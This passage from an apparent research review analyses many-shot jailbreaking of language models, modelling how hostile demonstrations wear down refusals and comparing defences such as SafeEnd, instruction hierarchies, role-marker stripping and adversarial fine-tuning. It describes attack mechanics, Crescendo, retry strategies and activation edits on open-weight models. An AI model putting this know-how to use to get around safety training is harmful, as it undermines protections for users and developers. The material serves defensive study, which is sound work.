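The arithmetic assumes that the model adds up demonstrations as independent pieces of evidence, in which case their order wouldn't matter. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of order not mattering. They gave a model data from a simple random process, let it generate more data points, and checked whether its predictions changed. The generated data contain no new information, so a model that weighed evidence correctly would make the same predictions on average before and after generating them.

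Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian after finding violations of Bayesian behaviour in Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models passed their tests over short runs, but over longer runs their predictions drifted, and their uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires. The tasks were deliberately artificial and the models are now old. For jailbreaks, the result suggests that the formula is more trustworthy for a handful of examples than for hundreds. Order matters for safety examples as well. Chen and colleagues found that the same refusal was far more effective at the end of the prompt than at the start.

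Their study also offers some support for the idea that evidence accumulates. They recorded the internal activations of two small models as each processed the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hostile examples. With each increase, the activations moved further from the region typical of harmful requests and closer to that of harmless ones. Chen and colleagues interpret this as temporary fine-tuning, in which each demonstration acts like one step of training on harmful data. Their proof is an approximation that assumes small steps, but it leads to a similar sum, with hostile examples pushing one way and safe examples the other.

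A second assumption is that the model has just two behaviours and that every refusal in the prompt counts towards the safe one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, found cases where refusals made models less safe. They combined three examples of refusal with a system prompt that gave the model either the role of a safe and harmless assistant or the task of producing safe responses. They applied six well-known jailbreaks, such as telling the model to play an amoral character, to the 520 requests in AdvBench, and used a guard model to judge the replies.

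| Model | Safe replies, role prompt | With three refusals | Safe replies, task prompt | With three refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 94.6% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 90.8% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 61.5% |

Wang and colleagues argue that examples of refusal reinforce a role but draw the model's attention away from a task instruction. This explanation is plausible for some of the models. But Qwen3-8B became slightly less safe even with the role prompt, and in reasoning mode, where it works through a problem before answering, the examples made it less safe with both prompts. Across all four of their test sets, the average effect of the refusals was −0.9 percentage points with the role prompt and −4.0 with the task prompt, each with a standard deviation of 5.4. The difference between role and task prompts is therefore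 less certain than the AdvBench results alone suggest. More important for the cost ratio, Δ for a safe example can be zero or negative, depending on the rest of the prompt. A deployer therefore has to test its examples with its own system prompt and model.

Finally, the surplus formula assumes that hostile and safe examples carry equal evidence, which there is no general reason to expect. The evidence in an example depends on how much more likely it is under one behaviour than under the other. Suppose a model complies with 1% of harmful requests under the safe behaviour and 90% under the harmful one. Compliance is then 90 times as likely under the harmful behaviour, so a hostile example carries evidence of ln 90, or about 4.5. Refusal is only 9.9 times as likely under the safe behaviour, so a safe example carries about 2.3. One hostile example would then cancel about two safe ones. If the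 model complied with 99% of harmful requests under the harmful behaviour, hostile and safe examples would carry equal evidence.

By the same reasoning, examples in which the model answers harmless questions should carry no evidence, because both behaviours would produce such answers. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) compares this idea with two alternatives. In the first, the model responds to the total number of compliant examples, harmful or not. In the second, the two kinds interact, and harmless examples might either amplify the harmful ones by making the model more cooperative or dilute them. If harmless compliance counts as evidence, an attacker can pad a prompt with innocent material, and an honest deployer's demonstrations of ordinary helpfulness may weaken the model's refusals. If it dilutes the harmful examples, those same demonstrations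 help protect the model with no extra effort from the deployer.

### When later examples count for less

Bigelow and colleagues keep the idea of accumulating evidence but allow each example to add less than the one before. Their formula for the log-odds of a behaviour after N demonstrations is

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The starting point b is the log-odds before any demonstrations, so it plays the same role as λ. γ sets how strongly the model responds to examples, and α sets how quickly their effect declines. If α is zero, every example counts equally and γ equals Δ. The remaining term describes activation steering, which directly edits the numbers that pass through the network. In this term, m is the size of the edit and a is the model's sensitivity to it.

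The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose that b = −6 (a prior of about 0.25%), α = 0.5, and nobody edits the activations, so m = 0. With γ = 1, the crossover comes at 6², or 36 demonstrations. With γ = 2, it comes at 3², or 9. Doubling the strength of learning cuts the number of demonstrations the attacker needs to a quarter, whereas in the simple mixture model it would cut it in half. When later examples count for little, a long attack relies on many weak pieces of evidence, so a small increase in the strength of each one greatly reduces the number needed.

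Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on personas, such as psychopathic and narcissistic ones. Each demonstration paired a question about whether the model would say a given statement with the yes or no answer that fitted the persona. They used up to 128 demonstrations and averaged the model's answers over 100 random selections of demonstrations. The correlation between predicted and observed crossover points was 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

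The formula fits well, but this is an easier problem than predicting jailbreaks. The researchers fitted its four numbers separately to each model and persona, then predicted results for activation edit sizes left out of the fitting. They did not predict the crossover for a new persona or a new model. Agreeing with an unpleasant statement is also very different from giving detailed help with a crime. And because the formula describes average behaviour, neither an attacker nor a developer can use it to tell whether one particular prompt will work.

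The formula can at least roughly reproduce the results of the attack on Vicuna. Starting from the 1% success rate without an attack, and with γ set to 2.15 and α to 0.54, it gives success rates of 8%, 48% and 83% for 1, 5 and 10 demonstrations, compared with measured rates of 8%, 45% and 87%. We fitted the two parameters to these three data points ourselves, so this illustrates the formula more than it tests it.

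Bigelow and colleagues used only prompts in which all the demonstrations pointed the same way. Their derivation can be extended to mixed prompts, because it starts by counting the examples that contradict each behaviour. With A hostile and D safe examples and no activation edit, it gives

log-odds = b + γ(A − D)/(A + D)^α

We can use this to repeat the head-to-head calculation, though the result is again an untested inference. If b = −6 and α = 0.5 as before, γ = 1, and the defender supplies ten safe examples, the attacker needs about 60 hostile examples for an even chance, compared with 36 against no defence. In the simple model, ten safe examples would raise the number needed by exactly ten. They have a larger effect here because they not only cancel hostile examples but also lengthen the prompt, which reduces the value of every example in it.

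With γ = 2, the attacker needs only about 29 examples. To withstand the original 60, the defender would need 32 safe examples instead of ten. Stronger learning helps the attacker in this version too, again because it makes the trained-in head start worth fewer examples.

The defender can use the activation term to restore that head start without adding examples. Suppose a = 2 and the developer applies an edit of m = −1, away from the harmful behaviour. The starting log-odds fall from −6 to −8, and the crossover without safe examples rises from 36 demonstrations to 64 at γ = 1, or from 9 to 16 at γ = 2. A hostile user of a hosted model can't reverse the edit, because it happens inside the network. With an open-weight model, the attacker also controls m. An edit of m = 1, towards the harmful behaviour, would cut the crossover from 36 to 16 at γ = 1, and m = 3 would bring the model to even odds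 with no demonstrations.

Both sides can push only so far, because very large edits just move the answers towards chance. In one small model, Phi-4-mini, the edits had no clear effect. Developers also have to consider ordinary users, because an edit shifts the log-odds whatever the prompt contains. An edit that makes the model more reluctant to help with crimes may also make it refuse legitimate questions that resemble criminal requests.

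## The order of text in the prompt and the order of moves

The formulas for mixed prompts include the numbers of hostile and safe examples but not their positions. Position matters a great deal, and on a hosted service the developer has more control over it than an attacker does. Chen and colleagues use this in a defence called SafeEnd, which adds one fixed demonstration to every prompt, after the user's final request and just before the model's reply. The demonstration is a question about getting past security checks, followed by a two-sentence refusal.

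### One refusal in three positions

Chen and colleagues tested placement by putting the same refusal at the start of the prompt, in the middle of the hostile examples, or after the request. The attack used 32 hostile examples against Llama-3.1-8B, with requests from HarmBench. We calculated the last column from the success rates.

| Position of the refusal | Attack success | Reduction in log-odds |
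|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | – |
| Start | 58.0% | 0.2 |
| Middle | 42.5% | 0.9 |
| End | 4.2% | 3.7 |

A refusal at the end of the prompt moved the log-odds about 16 times as far as one at the start. In the simple mixture model, a safe example provides the same amount of evidence wherever it appears in the prompt, so no single value of Δ can fit all three results. The uncertainty about how many hostile examples produced the 63.5% figure does not affect the comparison between start and end.

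The surplus formula also implies that a long enough attack should overwhelm a single refusal, but this did not happen within the range tested. As the attack grew from 32 to 256 hostile examples, its success rate against SafeEnd stayed at about 4% or lower on four models.

SafeEnd cut the success rate of the 32-example attack from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reductions are modest in percentage points because the attack rarely succeeded even without the defence. SafeEnd did much more against attacks that unfold over several turns. For example, it cut the success rate of Crescendo, which leads the conversation towards the harmful request in small steps, from 100% to 0% on AdvBench requests to GPT-4o.

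The defence had little effect on ordinary users in the tests. Chen and colleagues measured over-refusal with two sets of harmless prompts, XSTest and OKTest. Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on XSTest and from 8.0% to 8.4% on OKTest. Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 19.3% to 19.7% and from 1.6% to 3.2%. A rival defence that retrains the model raised Llama's rates to 28% and 17%. Scores on seven tests of general ability and long documents fell by less than a point each on all four models. The extra text added about 0.05 seconds to a reply, compared with 0.3 seconds for ten refusals.

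### Context as temporary training

Chen and colleagues apply their account of demonstrations as temporary fine-tuning to the defence as well as the attack. Reading an example, they argue, moves the model's activations in roughly the same direction as one step of training on it would. For N hostile examples and a request x, their formula is

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) × Σ ∇Z(x)∇Lᵢ

Here ΔZ(x) is the shift in the activations and η is the size of the training step. Lᵢ is the loss on example i, which is high when the model finds the harmful answer unlikely. ∇Lᵢ is the change in weights that would raise this loss fastest, so the minus sign makes the answer more likely. ∇Z(x) translates a change in weights into a change in activations. A refusal produces a shift of its own, and the two add up:

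ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

The formula holds only for small steps, because it omits terms of order η² and higher. A change large enough to turn refusal into compliance may be too large for the formula to hold.

Dividing by N also makes the shift an average over the examples, so if η stays fixed, 32 similar examples move the activations no further than one does. Many-shot attacks grow stronger as examples are added, and the formula can reproduce this only if η rises with N. Chen and colleagues do not derive such a rise.

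For SafeEnd, the larger gap is that a sum is the same in any order. Chen and colleagues suggest that one refusal can outweigh many hostile examples because safety training has taught the model to answer a wide range of harmful requests in nearly the same way, which makes a refusal a strong and concentrated signal. But that signal should then be just as strong at the start of the prompt. They also describe a version in which each token updates the model's effective weights in turn, so order could matter, but they do not work out how much.

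Placing the refusal after the request poses a further difficulty, because models of this kind read from left to right and later text can't change the activations already computed for the request. The refusal can only affect what the model computes afterwards, as it begins to reply. A simpler explanation fits the results at least as well: the most recent text strongly influences what comes next, and with SafeEnd that text is a refusal.

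### What SafeEnd's tests leave open

None of the attackers in the study designed an attack around SafeEnd. The defence uses the same published text every time, so an attacker can learn it in advance. On a hosted service the attacker can't delete or move it, but can write everything before it with that ending in mind. Chen and colleagues call for tests against more adaptive adversaries.

It is also unclear how well the model answers the user's request after the defence adds its demonstration. The request is then no longer the last question in the prompt, and the model might respond to the wrong one. The guard model that scored the replies would count an irrelevant reply to a harmful request as a success for the defence, so the zero success rates for attacks over several turns could partly reflect irrelevant replies.

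The tests of general ability are good evidence against the worst version of this problem, because a model that lost track of its questions would do badly at mathematics. They do not cover the legitimate prompt most similar to a many-shot attack, which gives many honest demonstrations and then a new case. The over-refusal tests covered only the two small models.

### Refusals and warnings on Claude 2.0

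Anthropic tested two prompt defences in its 2024 study of many-shot jailbreaking, on Claude 2.0, a model it has since replaced. Without a defence, an attack with 205 demonstrations succeeded 61% of the time. Putting twenty examples of refusal at the front of the prompt lowered the rate to 54%, while putting a written warning before the prompt and a short reminder after it lowered the rate to 2%.

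The weak effect of the refusals agrees with SafeEnd's result for the start position. The Anthropic researchers noted that more refusals might help against longer attacks, but they considered a defence impractical if it must grow with the attack.

Unlike the refusals, the warnings were instructions instead of examples, and one of them came last. The researchers tried neither warning alone and did not put refusals at the end, so the experiment can't separate the effect of wording from that of position. SafeEnd's results suggest that position accounted for a good part of the difference. The researchers also left side effects for later study. The first warning told the model that the coming question might be a trick and that it should feel free to refuse, which could easily make it refuse legitimate requests more often.

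### Giving some text more authority

Besides position, a developer can rely on an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of message sources that the model is trained to follow. OpenAI's hierarchy ranks system messages highest and tool outputs lowest.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise version of the rule. The model starts with all possible replies, keeps only those that satisfy the system message, then applies the constraints of each lower rank in turn. It ignores any lower-ranked instruction that would leave no acceptable reply. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the model should still answer in French when a user asks, because a French answer can keep the PIN secret. It should ignore a request for the PIN itself, since no reply can satisfy both instructions. When two instructions of equal rank conflict, the later one wins, so position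 still matters within a rank.

Models learn to treat the ranks differently because training presents them differently. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) explain in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that the training data show the model obeying system text, which never tells it to do something bad. Training teaches the model to produce assistant text. User and tool text comes from elsewhere and may contain errors, insults or harmful requests.

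Guo and colleagues at OpenAI strengthened the ranking in GPT-5-Mini through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies. A second model, without safety guardrails, wrote the conflicting lower-ranked messages and revised them after seeing which ones worked. Short programs graded the replies because a language model judge would have been easier to fool. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

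This kind of training can teach a model to refuse anything that looks like a conflict, so Guo and colleagues included harmless requests disguised as forbidden ones. Without these, robustness rose slightly further, to 95.7%, but the share of legitimate requests handled properly in the over-refusal tests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. Even with them, the trained model's replies to ordinary requests beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71% before training.

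### How well the ranking holds

*Control Illusion* (2025) reported that separating instructions into system and user prompts did not reliably establish which took priority, even in conflicts as simple as whether to answer in English or French. The best models have since improved a great deal. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. In some, a user asked the model to break a rule in the system prompt. In others, the model was carrying out a user's task when a tool's output gave it a contrary instruction. Scores are the share of conflicts in which the model followed the higher-ranked text.

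| Model | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Open-weight models averaged 78.6% and 55.5%, compared with 88.7% and 79.3% for closed ones. A failure here is often less serious than a jailbreak, because many of the rules concern things like the language or format of a reply. Models resisted instructions to leak information more often than instructions to change the format. The conflicting texts came from fixed templates, so the scores do not measure how well the models would resist an attacker who adapted to them.

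Wording gave deployers some extra protection. Stating the system prompt's rule more firmly and telling the model to ignore attempts to override it raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% on a matched set of conflicts. Detailed warnings about tool output raised the average for tool conflicts from 63.4% to 76.2%. The benefit varied widely by model. Grok 4.20 went from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Qwen 3 235B stayed at about 5%.

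OpenAI's tests of a later model point to the same weakness in tool output. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05% of the time when an automated attacker addressed it directly, and 3.77% of the time when the hostile instructions arrived through tools or other outside content. The test environments differed, so the two rates are only roughly comparable.

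Models follow an instruction hierarchy much less reliably when it has many ranks. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two ranks. With many ranks, the best of thirteen models resolved only 42.7% of cases correctly, and GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.4, resolved 39.4%. Developers who rely on rank will therefore do better with fewer ranks.

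*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in Chen and colleagues' position test, usually follows the user when user and system instructions conflict. Its activations still contained information about which instruction it would follow, and editing them raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. A model that gives system text so little weight probably depends more on what it read last, so SafeEnd's large effect on Llama-3.1-8B may be smaller in models that more strongly prioritise system text over user text.

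Guo and colleagues found something similar with a related defence, which repeats the trusted instruction after the untrusted text. It made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust and slightly less capable. After the training in ranking, adding defences of this kind reduced capability more for the same gain in robustness, and some made the model less robust.

### Control of the template

Authority and position both depend on the template, the fixed format that turns a conversation into a single sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each message starts and which role it belongs to. On a closed service, the company's software inserts these markers and decides where each piece of text goes, and the user can only fill in the space provided. The company can add a safety instruction after the user's message, give that instruction a higher rank, and keep both the instruction and the template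 secret.

On a closed service, the developer has the advantage of adding the last text to the prompt. An attacker can't gain that position by adding more hostile examples, even up to the prompt's length limit. With an open-weight model, the person running it assembles the prompt and can leave the safety text out.

The company can also remove role markers that a user has typed into a message, so that a forged conversation does not look like a real one. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with up to 48 hostile examples, in which the attacker had to use invented markers instead. On three of four sets of requests, removing the real markers was enough on its own to stop the jailbreaks. It worked best when combined with training on examples in which the model recovers from such attacks.

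Anthropic's earlier experiments had less favourable results. On Claude 2.0, its researchers tried swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes seemed to make the attack stronger, possibly because safety training had not covered such formats. With more demonstrations, the model's internal representations of the substitute labels also became more like those of the real ones. An attacker who supplies enough examples can thus use in-context learning to restore some of what the stripping removed. The two studies used different models and requests, and neither shows how well stripping works on current models.

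Removing markers does not affect messages that arrive through an official channel. Anthropic noted in 2024 that chat applications such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert invented assistant turns, so the basic many-shot attack required API access. A hostile user with a deployer's account can supply invented turns without typing any markers.

Developers have a harder time controlling the end of the prompt when an application uses tools. A web page or email returned by a tool enters the prompt after the system message and the user's request, which puts an outsider's text closest to the reply. To keep the last position, the developer would have to add text after every tool result.

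### A game with a leader and a follower

The developer of a deployed model may write last in the prompt, but it usually has to choose its defence first, and attackers can study that defence before choosing their attacks. Game theorists call this a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, in which the leader (here, the developer) commits to an action and the follower observes it and responds. *Automatic Dialectic Jailbreak* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the attacker the leader, because its system proposes an attack first and then looks for a defence.

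Suppose a developer can run either of two defences, and an attacker can use either of two attacks. The invented success rates are:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 5% | 60% |
| Defence B | 60% | 5% |

If the developer always uses defence A and attackers know it, they choose attack 2 and succeed 60% of the time. If the developer always uses defence B, attackers choose attack 1 and also succeed 60% of the time. Testing defence A against attack 1 alone would have given an accurate success rate of 5% for that attack, but a poor estimate of the risk after release.

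Now suppose the developer chooses a defence at random for each request, with equal chances, and the attacker can't see the result. Each attack then succeeds (5% + 60%)/2 = 32.5% of the time. Knowing the odds doesn't help the attacker. An even split is the developer's best option here. If it used defence A 60% of the time, attack 2 would succeed 38% of the time.

Retries weaken this protection. The next table gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, assuming that outcomes are independent once the defence is set. In the middle column, the developer chooses a defence at random for each account and keeps it. The attacker's best plan is then to alternate between the two attacks.

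| Attempts | Known, fixed defence | Hidden, chosen once per account | Hidden, chosen anew each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| 2 | 84% | 62% | 54% |
| 4 | 97% | 86% | 79% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

Choosing between the two defences anew each time is better for the developer than choosing once, because the attacker can't work through the possibilities one by one. But a hidden choice only multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs by about 2.3. This helps if the developer closes accounts after a few failures, but does little to stop someone who can try hundreds of times. The protection is weaker still if the two defences produce recognisably different refusals. If the choice is also fixed for each account, one failed attempt could reveal which attack to use.

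If the developer can run both defences on the same request, it should usually do so rather than choose one. If the defences failed independently, either attack would get past both only 5% × 60% = 3% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts would succeed 26% of the time. Real defences often share weaknesses, so the true figures would probably be higher.

### Retries and adaptation in practice

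To measure what persistent people can achieve, Guo and colleagues paid 127 testers to attack three systems: GPT-5-Mini, a version of it with extra training in ranking, and that version with a monitor that checked each reply. Testers could revise their attacks as often as they liked, and those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510.

| Defence | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt | Tasks on which the tester succeeded |
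|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33 | 1.5% | 36.2% |
| With training in ranking | 52 | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| With training and a monitor | 43 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

Testers broke the trained model on more than a tenth of the tasks, even though only 0.4% of their attempts succeeded. With 52 independent attempts per task, each with a 0.4% chance of success, they would have broken it on about 19%. The actual figure was probably lower because some tasks, or some testers' approaches, had almost no chance of success however often they tried.

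The tasks involved simple rules, such as keeping a password secret, because programs had to grade them. The results therefore aren't jailbreak rates for dangerous requests. They do show that training a model to rank instructions can make attackers spend more effort and succeed less often, even when they can adapt.

Many other defences have fared worse. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed attacks against 12 published defences and got past most of them over 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

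The side that can still change has the advantage of moving second. During the training in ranking, Guo and colleagues held the attacking model's weights fixed while the defending model improved, and the defender became steadily more robust. They then trained an attacking model against a frozen defender. Attacks rarely worked at first, but they succeeded more often as training went on. The monitor slowed this increase but didn't stop it. A company that hosts its model can respond to such an attacker by changing the defence again, but once it has released the weights, it can't change the copies that people have already downloaded.

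## Whether stronger learning from context helps attackers more

Many-shot jailbreaking looks like the attack most likely to benefit as models learn more from their prompts. The case that attackers gain more than defenders has four premises:

1. Models learn harmful behaviour from examples in the same way as they learn harmless tasks, so a developer can't remove one ability without damaging the other.
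2. Larger models learn faster from examples.
3. Safety training raises a model's starting resistance but does not slow the rate at which examples wear it down.
4. Context windows keep growing, so attackers can supply more examples.

If all four claims are true, each improvement in in-context learning reverses some of the effect of safety training. Most of the evidence for them comes from Anthropic's 2024 study of many-shot jailbreaking, and later research has raised problems for each claim.

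### How examples wear down resistance

Anthropic's researchers tested the attack on five models: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 demonstrations were enough to make all five adopt the harmful persona. They also gave Claude 2.0 requests involving violence, deception and other misuse. Five demonstrations had no effect, but 256 worked consistently. The success rate was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

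A success rate reveals little while an attack fails almost every time. The researchers therefore also recorded the probability that the model gave to a particular harmful reply, and took the negative logarithm. On this scale, 0 means the reply is certain, 1 means it has a 37% chance, and 5 means it has a 0.7% chance. As the number of demonstrations n grew, the average followed a power law:

−log P = Cn^(−α) + K

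C is the intercept, which sets the starting resistance. The exponent α sets how fast further demonstrations reduce that resistance, and K is the lower limit of the value.

If K is 0, an attacker needs C^(1/α) demonstrations to bring the value down to 1. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations needed at C = 5 | 625 | 25 |
| Demonstrations needed at C = 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
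| Effect of doubling C | 16 times as many | 4 times as many |

Doubling the starting resistance, C, makes the attack 16 times as long when the model learns slowly, but only four times as long when it learns faster. To make the attack require 10,000 demonstrations again at the higher exponent, the developer would have to raise C from 10 to 100. This would cut the chance of the harmful reply after one demonstration from about one in 22,000 to less than one in 10^43.

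A higher floor, K, would be a much better defence. If K were 1.5, no number of demonstrations could bring the value down to 1, and the chance of the harmful reply would stay below about 22%. But Anthropic's researchers saw no significant change in K during safety training.

The predicted erosion of safety training from faster learning depends on the formula. In the simple mixture model, a cut in the prior means the attacker needs extra examples, and doubling the evidence in each example only halves that extra number. This erosion is much milder than in the power law. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared the power law with a formula derived from Bayes' theorem, using seven models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The average error was 0.168 for the power law and 0.163 for the Bayesian formula, a difference that was not statistically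 significant. The existing data therefore don't show which formula to trust for predicting the effect of stronger learning.

### Whether harmful and harmless learning are separable

The Anthropic researchers found the same kind of curve on six harmless tests, including trivia and common-sense questions. They took this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism, and warned that it might be hard to block one without weakening the other. Bigelow and colleagues later found that their formula for the growth of harmful personas also fitted the harmless task of learning scrambled labels.

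Curves of the same shape are fairly weak evidence, because quite different processes can produce them. The Anthropic researchers described two simplified mechanisms that would produce a power law, but left it to others to look for either in a real model.

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) report results that ordinary in-context learning does not easily explain. They tested open models from the Llama and Qwen families on 50 clearly harmful requests, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Attack success often peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and then rose again near the maximum length. If the models were simply learning from examples, it should have risen steadily as the number of examples grew. Prompt length mattered more than the number of demonstrations. On the Llama models, harmless exchanges worked at least as well as harmful ones, and even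 meaningless filler weakened refusals.

However, the prompts that produced this pattern also contained a hostile instruction, so the model had been told to misbehave before it read any examples. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. Kim and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B before instruction training. As Anthropic's account predicts, harmful examples made the attack on that version stronger, while harmless ones did not.

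Models may therefore have two separate weaknesses: they learn compliance from examples, and their safety training becomes less reliable in very long prompts. Better in-context learning would make the first weakness worse, but a model that handled long prompts better might suffer less from the second.

Even a shared mechanism would not make the two kinds of learning inseparable. A developer needs training that stops the model from using its general ability to learn from context on examples of harmful compliance, which doesn't require finding and removing a separate component for harmful learning. We can test whether this is possible by retraining a model and checking what other abilities it has lost.

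### Whether larger models are more exposed

The best evidence on size comes from Anthropic's comparison of several models in the Claude 2.0 family, which had all gone through reinforcement learning but had different numbers of parameters. On many tasks, the larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful reply. Because one developer built all the models, the comparison comes closer to isolating size than tests of unrelated models do, but it covers only one old family.

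Experiments with toy models suggest that larger models may also need more training to build starting resistance. Arora and colleagues trained small networks on sequences generated by five random processes, then fine-tuned them on sequences from just one. This is a simple analogue of safety training, in which the developer favours one behaviour and wants to suppress the others. Small amounts of fine-tuning shifted the prior towards the favoured process but left the networks' ability to predict the other four intact, so examples in the context could bring the suppressed behaviour back. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before the prior moved. But the largest had only 114 million parameters, so this is weak evidence about how much safety training a commercial model needs.

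Tests from 2026 seem to show the opposite. In the attacks by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers far less often than the small models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 reached only 10.7% and 12.1% with 256 demonstrations.

The models in this comparison differ in more than size. They come from different developers and have had different safety training, and a commercial service may also filter its inputs or outputs. Kim and colleagues left most commercial models out of their tests because built-in filters would have prevented them from measuring the models directly. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because Chen and colleagues report their results for Qwen2.5-7B inconsistently. In one place they give a success rate of 39.5% with 32 demonstrations, but elsewhere they give 22.0% with 32 and 39.5% with 256.

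The results are still encouraging for developers, because they suggest that other differences between models can more than offset any vulnerability that comes with size. They do not establish whether the commercial models start with more resistance or lose it more slowly. A model that starts with high resistance (a high intercept) can score well against 32 examples and still fail against thousands. The rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 rose as the attacks grew longer, so their resistance was still weakening.

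### What safety training changes

The Anthropic researchers tracked how the power law changed during ordinary safety training, using both supervised learning, in which the model imitates good replies, and reinforcement learning. In tests of insults and deception, the intercept rose as training went on, but the exponent did not fall. The models became less likely to misbehave when they saw few or no examples, while lengthening an attack remained about as effective as before.

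Training against the attack itself did no better. The researchers fine-tuned a model on attacks with up to ten demonstrations, each followed by a harmless reply, then tested it on attacks with up to 30. The intercept again rose and the exponent barely moved. Reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model gave a similar result, and using the attack in as many as half of the training prompts made no clear difference.

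A high intercept can be enough to stop the attack if the context window is short. In the example above, an attacker facing C = 10 and α = 0.25 needs 10,000 demonstrations, which may not fit. But the Anthropic researchers also found that combining many-shot jailbreaking with another kind of jailbreak could lower the intercept, undoing some of the effect of training.

Arora and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the versions released before and after instruction and safety training. Training had reduced the prior probability of unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples both versions became almost certain to continue the unsafe pattern. This may not be true of every training method. In the toy models, training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs also changed what the networks had learned about each process, and made them worse at the behaviour it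 was supposed to favour.

Ackerman and Panickssery provide the main evidence against the third premise. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks in which the model's final reply refused the request or answered without insults. Half of these attacks used invented role markers in place of the real ones. The other examples were ordinary conversations and number sequences to continue, which helped preserve the model's ability to learn from harmless examples.

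They then tested the model on new requests from the two collections used in training, and on two collections it had never seen. The table gives the share of replies that a judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated inappropriate. The attacks contained 48 demonstrations, except those for the third harmful set, which contained 28.

| Requests | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| First harmful set, used in training | 44% | 2% |
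| Second harmful set, new | 29% | 1% |
| Third harmful set, new | 21% | 4% |
| Insults, used in training | 96% | 0% |

Fine-tuning both raised and flattened the curve. On three of the four sets, extra demonstrations no longer made the harmful reply more likely. Flattening the curve helps defenders far more than raising its intercept. With C = 10 and K = 0, cutting α from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise the number of demonstrations needed from 100 to 10 billion.

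After training, the model could still learn harmless tasks from its prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this with a puzzle that gave no instructions, only strings of ones and zeros, each followed by "odds" or "evens". The model worked out the rule from up to 64 examples as well as it had before training. It also refused fewer legitimate requests on a test of over-refusal, while still refusing the harmful ones. Its average score on a conversation test was 7.73 out of 10, not significantly different from its 7.85 before training.

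Fine-tuning made replies to ordinary users somewhat worse. In side-by-side comparisons of replies from long, harmless conversations, the judge preferred the original model's about 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's about 22%. The fine-tuned model had lost some of the explanatory style it got from Meta's training. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations in the training data would fix this.

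Ackerman and Panickssery succeeded where Anthropic's researchers had failed, which they attribute to including attacks with invented markers in the training data. We think the length of the attacks may matter at least as much. Anthropic trained on up to ten demonstrations and tested on up to 30, so the model had to resist attacks up to three times as long as any it had been trained on. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 demonstrations for harmful requests and up to 65 for insults, and tested on no more than 48.

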